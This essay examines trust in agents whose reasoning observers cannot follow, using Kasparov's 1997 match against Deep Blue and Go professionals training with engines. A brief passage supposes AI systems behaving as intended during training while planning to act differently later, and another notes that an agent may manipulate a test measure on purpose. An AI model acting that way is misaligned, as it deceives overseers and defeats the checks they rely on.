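# How people respond to agents whose reasoning they cannot follow

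## Trusting results without understanding decisions

People often act on the decisions of an agent that reasons better than they do. A patient takes the drug that a specialist prescribes, and a chess professional adopts an opening move because a computer rates it highly. They can see that the agent usually succeeds, but not why it made this particular choice. An opaque decision, as the term is used here, is one whose reasons the observer cannot follow, whether or not those reasons are good. People have long had to decide when to accept opaque decisions, and capable machines have made the problem common.

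Suppose a chess club player rated 1800 faces a grandmaster rated 2500, which *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* gives as a typical rating for that rank. At some point the club player sees five sensible moves for the grandmaster, has no way to choose among them, and gives each a probability of 20%. Yet the club player has almost no doubt about the result. The international chess federation's table for converting ratings into expected scores (FIDE, 2023) gives the stronger player 0.99 points per game when the gap is 620 to 735 points. Since a draw counts as half a point, the club player's chance of losing is between 98% and 99%. A common alternative formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) with D as the rating gap, gives the grandmaster a similar expected score of about 0.98.

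The 20% figures don't necessarily reflect carelessness either. *Chess move prediction* reports that Maia-2, which predicts human moves from a player's rating and the position on the board, is right about 53% of the time. The club player can reasonably be sure of the result while unsure of the next move.

### Why the move is uncertain and the result is not

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explained why a player cannot predict exactly where a stronger opponent would move in every position. A player who could do so would be able to make the same moves, and would therefore be at least as good as the opponent. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states the general rule that where a domain is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

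The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about something like a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The principle fails in noughts and crosses, where anyone who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly and a superior intelligence can only draw. A reader of the Arbital entry also objected that a person with enough patience could predict a chess program's every move by doing its calculations by hand. That is true in theory, but this person would then also be playing as well as the program, though very slowly, which is consistent with the argument. The objection does show that someone can reproduce a decision exactly without knowing why it is a good one.

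The weaker player can still make some predictions under this principle. Yudkowsky, who reported playing about two games a year, could guess that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would win and would not allow checkmate on the next move. He could also guess, with less confidence, that Kasparov would not leave his queen open to capture. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term to describe how an observer becomes less sure of an agent's exact actions, but more sure of the outcome they will lead to, as the agent becomes more capable.

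Yudkowsky's main example shows that confidence about who will win a chess game is not built up from confidence about each move. He imagined writing down his own probabilities for Kasparov's move in every position and having a computer pick moves at random in those proportions. On each turn he would be exactly as uncertain about the computer's move as about Kasparov's. He was sure he would lose to Kasparov, but he expected to beat the computer easily, because he would always play the best move he could see and the computer would play it only some of the time.

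An observer should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on the opponent. If the random player makes a move that the observer thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Kasparov makes the same move, the observer should expect to lose sooner. Arbital explains that a strong player chooses a move only if they judge its expected value to be higher than that of every other available move. An observer who thought the move unlikely therefore thought it was unlikely to be the best one. When the strong player chooses it, the most likely explanation is that the move has merits the observer missed.

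An observer can trust a result without understanding the decisions behind it only because they cannot work out all the consequences of their own beliefs. In a game, a mind with unlimited computing power could follow every sequence of moves to its end and see the result. A human player makes separate guesses about individual positions, and separately believes that the opponent is good at winning.

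One reader, in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, saw nothing special in predicting a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet anyone can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads, and the coin is not intelligent. A different reader, commenting under *Belief in Intelligence* on the forum LessWrong, gave a good answer by comparing Kasparov with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the probability of each bounce can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom without knowing anything else. The probabilities of Kasparov's moves are the same as the random imitator's, so predicting the result also requires knowing that Kasparov is trying to win.

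How opaque an agent's decisions are also depends on the observer. A grandmaster's move may baffle a club player but be routine to another grandmaster. In *Vingean Agency*, a later essay on the same idea, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more, so he can narrow down what she will do only by asking what would serve her goals. If he comes to understand more than she does, he can predict her directly and no longer has to reason from her goals.

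Unpredictability alone is not a sign of skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program can surprise people just by searching options they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall. The club player is right to respect the grandmaster's strange move only because the player already knew how skilled the grandmaster was.

### Three grounds for accepting an opaque decision

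That prior knowledge can be a track record, the observed rate at which an agent's past decisions of a given kind turned out well. A chess rating, for example, summarizes a player's past results in a single number. Many people are satisfied with this kind of evidence. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations of AI systems, most participants wanted to know a system's measured accuracy before trusting it. One was "less concerned about how it's getting there." Some were also reassured by weaker evidence, such as the size of the system's data set or the reputation of the company that made it.

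A track record is evidence only about decisions like those already seen. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes trust based on such a record as trust in the evaluation scheme, which is justified only if the cases in the evaluation match those the user will meet later. The chess program Stockfish is rated more than 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached, yet, as *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes, it misjudges some blocked positions that people can see at once are drawn. Its record is excellent for chess positions in general but worse for blocked ones, and someone who cannot follow its reasoning may not know which record applies.

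An independent check avoids this problem by testing the result itself. Arbital gives the example of showing people in the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would lack the physics to recognize it as a way to cool a house, but if they could run the machine, they would feel the room getting colder. In mathematics, a computer can check each step of a proof that no human has followed.

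But a check covers only what it tests. The cold room doesn't show whether the machine is safe to sleep beside. Similarly, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* notes that a test of whether an AI system discriminates against some group may be quite different from a test of how well it performs in general.

A check also becomes less reliable when people use it to select results. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses this as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a target. Tall people are on average better at basketball, but a coach who picks a team on height alone will probably be disappointed, because height and ability are only loosely related. With stronger selection the relationship can fail altogether, and an intelligent agent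 may manipulate the measure on purpose. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of a good result when the agent was aiming to pass it, unless the test is one of the few, such as checkmate in chess, that measure exactly what people want.

The remaining ground for trust is an explanation that the observer can follow, and some people require one. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) lists several rationales that people may use to judge AI systems. One of them, the "black box rationale", starts from the premise that we should not trust what we cannot question and explain. Applied strictly, this premise would rule out trusting much of ordinary medicine and nearly all advice from stronger chess players.

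An explanation may not give the real reason for a decision. Suppose the grandmaster, asked after the game about a bishop sacrifice, shows a line of play that wins by force. If the club player can verify the line, the move was good, even if the grandmaster sacrificed the bishop on a hunch and found the line only afterwards. The explanation works as a check on that move, but it is a poor guide to the grandmaster's next sacrifice, because the hunch may produce moves for which no such line exists. An explanation that the listener cannot verify is weaker still, because it is only another statement from an agent whose judgment was already in question.

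An explanation can also describe an agent's method without explaining any single decision. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played Kasparov, could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible sequences of moves. As Arbital notes, this gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so.

### Competence and goodwill

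Relying on an agent's competence means expecting it to achieve its aims. This differs from trusting its goodwill, which means expecting those aims to take one's own interests into account. There can be overwhelming evidence of an agent's competence and no evidence of its goodwill. A club player facing a grandmaster, for example, has complete confidence in the grandmaster's ability and expects to lose because of it.

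Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a visitor to a strange city whose local friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. That confidence depends on the friend's knowledge of the city and ability to plan a route, and just as much on the friend's wanting the visitor to catch the flight. A driver with the same skill but a different purpose would make equally unpredictable turns and arrive somewhere else.

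People often don't distinguish the two when they talk about trust. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), drawing on research about trust between people, describes trust as a willingness to take a risk in the belief that things will probably turn out well. It includes competence, responsibility and dependability among the qualities that people assess. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses a more demanding account from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a trustworthy person is competent in the relevant domain, knows that someone is relying on them, and gives weight to that when deciding what to do. The last condition is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe another person's motives directly.

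A good track record is limited evidence that an agent means well, because an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity may behave identically for as long as good behavior suits it. *Embedded Agency* raises this possibility for AI systems, which might behave as intended during training while planning to act differently later. The problem matters less to a professional who analyzes a game with Stockfish, because they know what the program is searching for and need to worry only about how well it searches. A patient or an investor usually has to judge the adviser's motives as well.

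### Deference, admiration, awe and confusion

One response to an opaque decision is deference, which means accepting another's judgment because it is theirs, without having assessed the reasons for it. People can defer without feeling any warmth, relying on a rating table, or defer to someone they dislike.

People feel admiration for excellence in another. They can admire without accepting anything, as when a club player admires a grandmaster's attack while doing everything possible to stop it. People feel awe at something vast that is beyond their present understanding. They feel confused when they cannot fit what they see into any explanation they have. This can happen whether the agent has an excellent reason or none at all, so people cannot tell from confusion alone whether to defer.

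Nine cases show how these responses work out in practice. They differ mainly in how well anyone can tell whether acceptance was right. Three involve machines: Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, Go and chess professionals learning from programs, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with AI in November 2026, which no human has read. The quality of these results is seldom in dispute, because games have winners and a computer can check a proof. Four are groups of experiments on advice from systems people cannot inspect, obscure language, the copying of useless steps, and the effects of awe and admiration on judgment. In most of these, the experimenters know whether the advice or demonstration deserved to be followed and can count the mistakes. The last two are philosophical disputes, one about when a novice should defer to an expert and the other about whether human beings should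 expect to understand God's reasons for permitting evil. Acceptance is much harder to check in these disputes, because the novice is poorly placed to judge the expert and the parties to the argument about God disagree about what the track record is.

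## Kasparov against Deep Blue, 1997

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played six games in New York against IBM's Deep Blue. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) reports that most experts expected him to score at least four points again. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. In each of the first two games, Deep Blue played moves that Kasparov could not explain, and people have argued ever since about how he interpreted them.

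Kasparov began the match expecting to win and thinking he knew how computers played. This was not Vingean uncertainty, in which a person is sure of the result but not of the moves. But IBM showed him none of the new version's games beforehand, so he had no track record by which to judge it. Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, told Scientific American for *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the team had roughly doubled the machine's speed since 1996 and enabled its chips to recognize more features of a position. The new version examined 100 to 200 million positions a second and usually looked six to eight pairs of moves ahead. Even so, Campbell thought a drawn match was the most likely result.

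### Game 1 and the bug

By the end of game 1, Kasparov had two pawns side by side, each two squares from becoming a queen. Deep Blue, playing Black, was losing and could do little except delay them. On its 44th move, it sent its rook to the opposite end of the board (44...Rd1), where it did nothing to hold the pawns back. Kasparov pushed one of the pawns, and the game was over.

Campbell explained the move in Foo's radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. The machine had been calculating a move that would make the game last as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a very bad one. He said a bug was responsible and the move was random. He had also heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic behind it.

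The statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Campbell for his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), went further, arguing that the move convinced Kasparov that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence", and that this badly shook his confidence (quoted in Boyd, 2015). People can easily imagine a hidden reason for a strange move in a losing position. The machine might have calculated far enough ahead to find that every natural move also lost, so its choice made no difference.

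Kasparov denied this through his longtime aide, Mig Greengard, who told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play. Kasparov has an obvious interest in denying it, but the evidence against his denial is weak. Campbell knew about the night of analysis only by hearsay, and he called his own account of Kasparov's thinking a theory that might not be true.

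Kasparov's memories also fit poorly with Silver's reading. In an extract from his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, posted by Leto in the forum thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Kasparov recalls wondering, as he lost game 2, how "the time-wasting computer from game one" could have played so well. He would have been less surprised if he had come away from game 1 believing in a superior intelligence. But he was writing twenty years later and may have remembered his first impression as lower than it was. Schaeffer and Plaat described him as exuberant straight after game 1, but that was before his team had spent a night studying the move.

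Silver's claim also appears in *Man vs Machine*, an article on Kasparov's own website. The article reads like an encyclopedia entry, includes a stray "citation needed", and refers to Kasparov in the third person throughout, so it isn't an admission by him.

Some chess players doubt the bug as well. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a programmer asked who would write a chess program that ever chose a move at random, but a bug can cause this without anyone intending it. *Man vs Machine* describes the move as a fail-safe for when the program could not settle on one. Shams (2012), a forum user who copied out part of Silver's account, found the whole story "a bit silly". In the copied passage, Campbell told Silver that Kasparov never came up with the theory that the move was a bug. If Campbell is right, Kasparov never considered the correct explanation.

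### Game 2 and the charge of cheating

The bug produced a bad move in a game Deep Blue was already losing. The moves that made Kasparov suspect cheating were good ones that Deep Blue played in game 2 after a long calculation. Later accounts often confuse the two. TIME, for example, suggested that the move he found so unlike a machine's may have been caused by the bug.

Kasparov played Black in game 2 and chose an opening in which the pawns block each other and long-term planning matters more than calculation. Computers were weak in such positions. By move 36 his pieces were cramped, and Deep Blue had an obvious way to win two pawns by sending its queen into his half of the board (36.Qb6). In *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), the chess journalist Albert Silver explains that programs of the time usually captured whatever they could, and that Kasparov liked to leave a pawn as bait to steer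 the game. According to notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, most programs took the pawns here immediately. Kasparov would then have advanced a pawn in the center, which would have freed his bishop and queen and given him real chances.

Deep Blue avoided the trap. It exchanged one pair of pawns (36.axb5 axb5), then blocked Kasparov's central pawn with its bishop (37.Be4). These moves won nothing immediately, but they took away Kasparov's only source of activity. Grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called the bishop move "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead".

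Kasparov believed that only the best players in the world could find 37.Be4. After game 3 he publicly suggested that human players might have been making moves for the machine, which infuriated Campbell. A week after the match he wrote instead that Deep Blue had shown "a very human sense of danger". In both explanations, Kasparov assumed that calculation alone could not have produced the move.

Schaeffer and Plaat showed how Deep Blue could have found 37.Be4. It spent about 15 minutes on the move, five times as long as usual. It first rated the queen move higher because that won material, but deeper search lowered the rating because Kasparov would get too much in return. The bishop move kept the gains without the drawbacks. All of this was within the range of its search, and the programmers could explain the move even though Kasparov could not follow it.

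IBM had no quick way to convince Kasparov. He asked for the machine's logs, which IBM eventually put on its website. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, commented under an article by Albert Silver that the team hadn't thought publishing them was a big deal. He also asked why IBM should have to prove a negative. Another reader replied that IBM could have altered the logs before printing them, and that only a demonstration on the original machine would have settled it. The reader was right that records kept by the accused party are weak evidence, but nobody in the exchange produced any sign of tampering.

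Programs unconnected to IBM provided better evidence. Albert Silver reports that Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, three of the strongest engines (chess programs) of 2015, all choose 36.axb5. Kasparov found that in less than ten seconds the engine on his laptop rated 37.Be4 slightly higher than the alternatives. These checks show that a computer can find the moves without human help, which was the main thing Kasparov had doubted, though they can't show what happened in the machine room in 1997. In *Deep Thinking* he admitted he had been wrong and said he owed the Deep Blue team an apology.

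The engines also made the moves look less special. In Komodo's analysis, the tempting queen move would have been strong too if White had followed it with the same bishop move. Kasparov's laptop rated 37.Be4 as nearly equal to the queen move he had expected. He had taken a good move for a miraculous one, and he carried this impression into the rest of the game.

### The resignation

Over the next few moves Deep Blue's queen and rook broke into Kasparov's position. He gave one check with his queen, and Deep Blue moved its king toward the center instead of into the safer corner. On move 45 it attacked his queen with its rook, and he resigned.

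People following the game online analyzed it overnight with their own engines, and by morning they had found that Kasparov could have drawn instead of resigning. His team told him the next day when they went to lunch. He could have moved his queen deep into White's position (45...Qe3), let White capture his bishop, and then drawn by perpetual check, a series of checks that the king cannot escape, so the position keeps repeating. He said he had never before resigned a drawn position.

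Kasparov had considered sacrificing the bishop for some checks, but he thought it looked hopeless. He explains in *Deep Thinking* that computers are especially good at seeing long sequences of checks. Deep Blue had passed up simple ways to make its king safe, and he could not imagine it doing so if the checks led to a draw. He was sure he would never have given up so easily against a human in the same position.

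Campbell and Greengard give similar explanations for why Kasparov missed the draw. Campbell thought Kasparov might have seen it if he had not assumed that Deep Blue was incapable of the mistake that allowed it. Greengard said that a player facing a human would think the opponent might have miscalculated and would try the checks, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". He asked how anything could play like God and then like an idiot in the same game. Kasparov had asked his team a similar question over lunch, and his wording suggests awe as well as confusion.

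Kasparov deferred to the machine by accepting its apparent judgment that the checks were harmless instead of working them out himself. Deference was probably not the only reason he resigned. He had spent nearly four hours in the kind of passive position he hated, and he wanted to save some energy and dignity for the next game. Greengard was speaking on Kasparov's behalf, so his account does not independently support Kasparov's.

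Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue allowed a draw by perpetual check without detecting it, because the perpetual check lay slightly beyond the depth of its search. Two days after the game, C.J. Tan of IBM announced on stage that the team had since had the machine analyze 45...Qe3. The Independent reported that it took several minutes to find that the move draws.

Later engine analysis mostly supports the draw, but it is harder than people thought in 1997. White can stop the black queen's repeated checks by giving back the bishop and pushing a dangerous pawn (46.Qxd6 Re8 47.Qd7+ Re7 48.Qc6 Qxe4 49.d6). In 2007 an analyst using the engine Rybka thought White's attack would continue from there. Ten years later, in the thread where Leto posted, MikeGL and Milos both defended the draw. Using Stockfish 8, MikeGL found an improvement for Black that the engine scored as equal (0.00). Another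 user followed this line further and found no clear win for White, whose king was too exposed. Tsvetkov, a frequent contributor to the thread, insisted that White wins in every line. His engine scored one possible endgame as about seven pawns in White's favor, while another user's three engines scored it as equal.

The position was therefore very probably a draw, although nobody has proved it, and Kasparov would have had to find several more difficult moves to hold it. Deep Blue's final rook move may also have been a slip, because Stockfish rated exchanging queens or giving a check as stronger.

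Kasparov resigned game 2 because he overestimated the machine. He wrote that the game left a scar in his memory and kept him from concentrating properly for the rest of the match. In game 6 he allowed a well-known knight sacrifice on move 8 and resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two opening moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said that he had taken the risk on purpose because he thought a computer would not give up a knight without a concrete gain. If so, he lost game 6 because he underestimated the machine.

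### How likely a baffling move is to be a mistake

The less often an opponent makes mistakes, the more benefit of the doubt it deserves when a move looks senseless. As an invented example, suppose an agent errs on 2% of its moves. 80% of its errors look senseless to us, and so do 10% of its good moves, because we can't always see the point of them. In 1,000 moves it makes 20 errors, of which 16 look senseless, and 980 good moves, of which 98 look senseless. So only 16 of the 114 senseless-looking moves, or about 14%, are errors.

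If the agent errs on 20% of its moves and nothing else changes, the answer is very different:

| Share of moves that are errors | Errors that look senseless, per 1,000 moves | Good moves that look senseless, per 1,000 moves | Chance that a senseless-looking move is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16/114, about 14% |
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 160/240, about 67% |

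If e is the share of moves that are errors, the chance that a senseless-looking move is an error is 0.8e / (0.8e + 0.1(1 − e)). This chance is more than one half when e is above one in nine, or about 11%.

In Spicer's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell recalled many times during Deep Blue's development when a move upset the team, who assumed it was a bug and found after a long investigation that every alternative was worse. As the programs grew stronger, a strange move was increasingly likely to be good. The formula predicts the same pattern when e falls. Campbell explained that human players automatically rule out moves that seem to make no sense, a habit that works nearly all the time but occasionally excludes a good move.

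Someone with Campbell's experience would have had good grounds to assume that 44...Rd1 had a hidden reason, but would have been wrong. At a 2% error rate, that assumption is mistaken for about one baffling move in seven. If Silver is right, part of Kasparov's problem was that he treated a probable explanation as certain. In effect, he would have set e to zero, so that no move could count as an error, however bad it looked.

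He may also have used the wrong error rate. An agent with an overall error rate of 2% may err much more often in some kinds of position than in others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it errs on 20% of moves in difficult positions, which make up one in 20, and on about 1% elsewhere. Its overall rate is still about 2%. But in a difficult position, a senseless-looking move has a 67% chance of being an error, compared with less than 8% elsewhere. If the bug in game 1 could appear only in rare circumstances, Deep Blue's general strength was weak evidence of its reliability in those circumstances.

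Kasparov's beliefs about what computers did best explain his resignation in game 2 better than a simple overestimate of the machine does. He knew that computers were better at some things than others, and he thought they were best at long sequences of checks. He was right about most such sequences, but this one ran slightly too deep for the machine to search in full. The king's step toward the center should have looked more suspicious than it did, because the machine's search had not found the danger when it chose where to put its king.

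Kasparov also had little reason to be surprised that a machine could play both brilliantly and badly in the same game. An agent that errs on only 2% of its moves has about a 60% chance of making at least one error in a 45-move game, assuming independent errors (1 − 0.98^45 ≈ 0.60). Schaeffer and Plaat noted that most classic games contain flaws too.

The cheating charge came from a misjudgment in the other direction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Kasparov thought there was a 1% chance that IBM had secret human help, that a strong grandmaster would find 37.Be4 half the time, and that a machine would find it once in 1,000 tries. Seeing the move should then have raised his estimate of human help to about 83%. If the machine would also find it half the time, the move is not evidence of human help, and his estimate should stay at 1%. His suspicion was reasonable given what he believed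 about computers, but he had formed those beliefs from weaker computers. He later wrote that he would have reacted completely differently if he had seen Deep Blue play a single move like it before the match.

The chance that a senseless-looking move is an error also depends on who is watching. If only 1% of the agent's good moves look senseless to a stronger player, instead of 10%, a senseless-looking move is an error about 62% of the time, even at a 2% error rate. Kasparov, among the best players in history, had more reason than almost anyone to trust his own sense that a move was wrong.

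Campbell advised players to just try to play reasonable moves, without building a model of the computer at all. In game 2 that would have meant working out the checks after 45...Qe3, as Kasparov says he would have done against a human. Resigning guaranteed him zero points. Playing on would have taken some time and energy, but even a small chance that the machine had made a mistake would have made it worth the effort.

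## Go and chess professionals learning from machines, 2016 to 2026

The best Go professionals stayed ahead of machines for almost twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. In this board game, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and they capture stones by surrounding them completely. Go has far too many possible positions for a program to search the way Deep Blue searched chess.

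In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, by four games to one. Professionals soon began studying with similar programs, and have now had about ten years to find out how much they can learn from moves that come without explanations.

### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the side facing the center. Professionals normally played such moves closer to the edge, because a stone on the fifth line leaves the opponent a lot of territory between it and the edge. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. According to Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, the commentators almost unanimously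 said no human would play it, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply.

DeepMind's engineers used the program to estimate a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. AlphaGo could make this estimate because it had first learned from games between human experts which moves were plausible. The figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. About 325 of the board's 361 points were still empty, and no professional would have considered playing on most of them, usually for good reason. Even if 300 of those moves each had a one in 10,000 chance, together they would make up only 3% of human choices. Most moves this rare are bad, so the commentators' first reaction was reasonable. They had some reason to give AlphaGo more credit than they would give a person, but at that point it had won only one game against Lee.

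Opinion changed largely because AlphaGo won the second game too. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because after a win people can find a use for many of the winner's stones, and Hassabis was describing his own company's program.

Lee said he had thought AlphaGo worked by calculating probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Like Kasparov in 1997, he assumed that calculation alone could not produce such a move, but he credited the machine, whereas Kasparov had suspected a person. In a documentary about the match, a DeepMind engineer called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

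Two games later, AlphaGo played strange moves that really were mistakes. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reports in *The Third Go Match Between Humans and Machines Begins* that Lee's 78th move in game 4 fell outside what AlphaGo had calculated. The program then made a series of elementary errors and resigned. Anyone who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's baffling moves were always brilliant would have misjudged these errors.

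### Training with engines

DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017. By then its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned the game without studying human play, and programmers soon released free engines inspired by it. South Korean professionals now mostly use one called KataGo. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review published a feature by Michelle Kim on how they train with it, and Griffin (2026) reposted the feature as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*.

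Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, starts every morning with KataGo. The program marks its suggested next move with a blue spot, and he rearranges the stones on the screen to try to work out why. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go) found that his moves matched an engine's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all the players in the study.

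Even he does not understand all of the engine's moves. Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, told the magazine that the intuition she had built up over years "turned out to be wrong". KataGo shows her each move's probability of winning but not the reasons for it. She said that learning from it was "less about rationally thinking through each move" and more about developing a gut feeling. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, said that top players could not yet deduce the general principles behind the moves.

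There may be no such principles to find. A computer chess forum user, replying to Matovic's post *Article* (2026) about the feature, suggested that today's neural networks learn many surface patterns and not the deeper ones. If so, building intuition from many examples may be the best way to learn what the engine has learned.

A player who learns in this way does more than defer to the engine, because they must choose every move in a tournament without it. Their results show whether their new judgment is any good. They can also test their ideas between games. In Lantz's interview *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse describes guessing that a certain way of playing would gain half a point, checking with KataGo, and finding that it lost three. He then tries to work out why and refines his theory. Before engines, he would have had to trust stronger players, and probably travel to Asia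 to find enough of them.

Morse thinks this works only if the player forms a question before looking at the answer. He finds that weaker players have become far too confident that a move is right whenever it matches KataGo's recommendation. Strong players defer less. In commentaries on his own games, Shin Jin-seo has sometimes pointed out a KataGo recommendation he believes is an error and given the move he thinks is correct.

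Engines have also made some players less deferential toward other people. Kim Chae-young used to feel that the top male players were invincible. She has since checked their games with an engine and knows that they make mistakes too.

Lee retired three years after losing to AlphaGo. He told the magazine that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, has complained that it is tiring to watch the same openings again and again. Morse, by contrast, has the impression that openings now depend less on memorized sequences and more on general principles, though he admits that he doesn't know much about how the top professionals work with engines.

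Lee has also spoken well of learning from machines. Asia Business Daily reported in December 2025 that he recalled teachers forbidding certain moves that engines play freely, and concluded that humans were the ones trapped by fixed ideas. *AI Has Advanced Since AlphaGo* (Jang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo the difference between heaven and earth.

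### Whether professionals improved

Lee reported an impression, but researchers have also used engines to grade old and new games by the same standard. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, KataGo estimated how often the player would go on to win, and how often KataGo's own choice would have won. The move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's choice would win 52% of the time and the player's move 49%, the move scores 97.

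The scores changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose clearly. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. This move had been coming later and later as the number of past games grew, but after 2016 the trend reversed sharply and players began to make it earlier.

The results below account for differences between players and between stages of the game. Each result is the difference in win rate, in percentage points, compared with moves played before 2016 other than the new move.

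| Type of move | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves, but afterward they were almost as good. They improved by about 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as other moves did.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, disagrees in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* and thinks the same data suggest that engines have had a minimal effect on human performance. A gain of 0.6 points is hard to notice on a single move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains come to about 18 points by move 60 if they simply add up. This probably exaggerates the benefit in a game between people, because KataGo's estimates assume that both sides will play the rest of the game at its own level. Humans can easily lose a lead of a point or two that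 would be worth a lot between engines.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved just by memorizing the engine's moves. About 40% of the moves in their data matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016. (The 40% is higher than Shin Jin-seo's 37.5%, so match rates evidently depend a lot on which moves researchers count.) Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players' replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the engine's choices, which should have made a memorized sequence useless.

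The last test added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the data, dated just before the superhuman programs appeared. If players had been copying novelties that engines invented, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

These tests are good evidence against the memorization of whole games, but they do not establish understanding. A player can repeat a memorized pattern in one corner of the board while the position as a whole is new. A player may also have learned a move from another engine, and that move would count as the player's own in the first test. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorization cannot be the whole explanation and leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

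Other researchers have since confirmed the improvement. One group examined 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals and found the largest gains early in the game. Memorized openings would help most at this stage, but so would better judgment, because players cannot yet calculate much exactly.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that merely observing an AI's actions may bring players no meaningful improvement, while observing its reasoning process does seem to help. In Go, this means seeing which alternatives the engine considered and how it rated them, not reading an explanation in words. This fits Morse's account of how he learns.

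Professionals have also begun to play more complicated games. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network and used KataGo to estimate how strongly they depend on one another. The resulting number, which they call tension, is high when a single move can affect several groups at once. Professional games since 2016 have had higher tension than earlier ones, close to that of games between copies of the engine Leela Zero.

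But the rise began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so engines can hardly explain all of it. It was steepest in the years just after AlphaGo's victory. In balanced positions, human error rates still climb through the middle of the game as unresolved fights accumulate, while engines' error rates stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to reach the kinds of positions engines play, but not to handle them as well as engines do.

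### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, so he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Morse estimates that this is worth about 18 points. That is still a small advantage against a strong engine. *Can't stop AI in Go*, in the Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that the Chinese engine FineArt wins about 90% of quick games against professionals at this handicap, and that Lee has said he lost to an AI even with two extra stones.

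The conditions helped Shin Jin-seo in other ways. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turn. The organizers had also turned down settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games.

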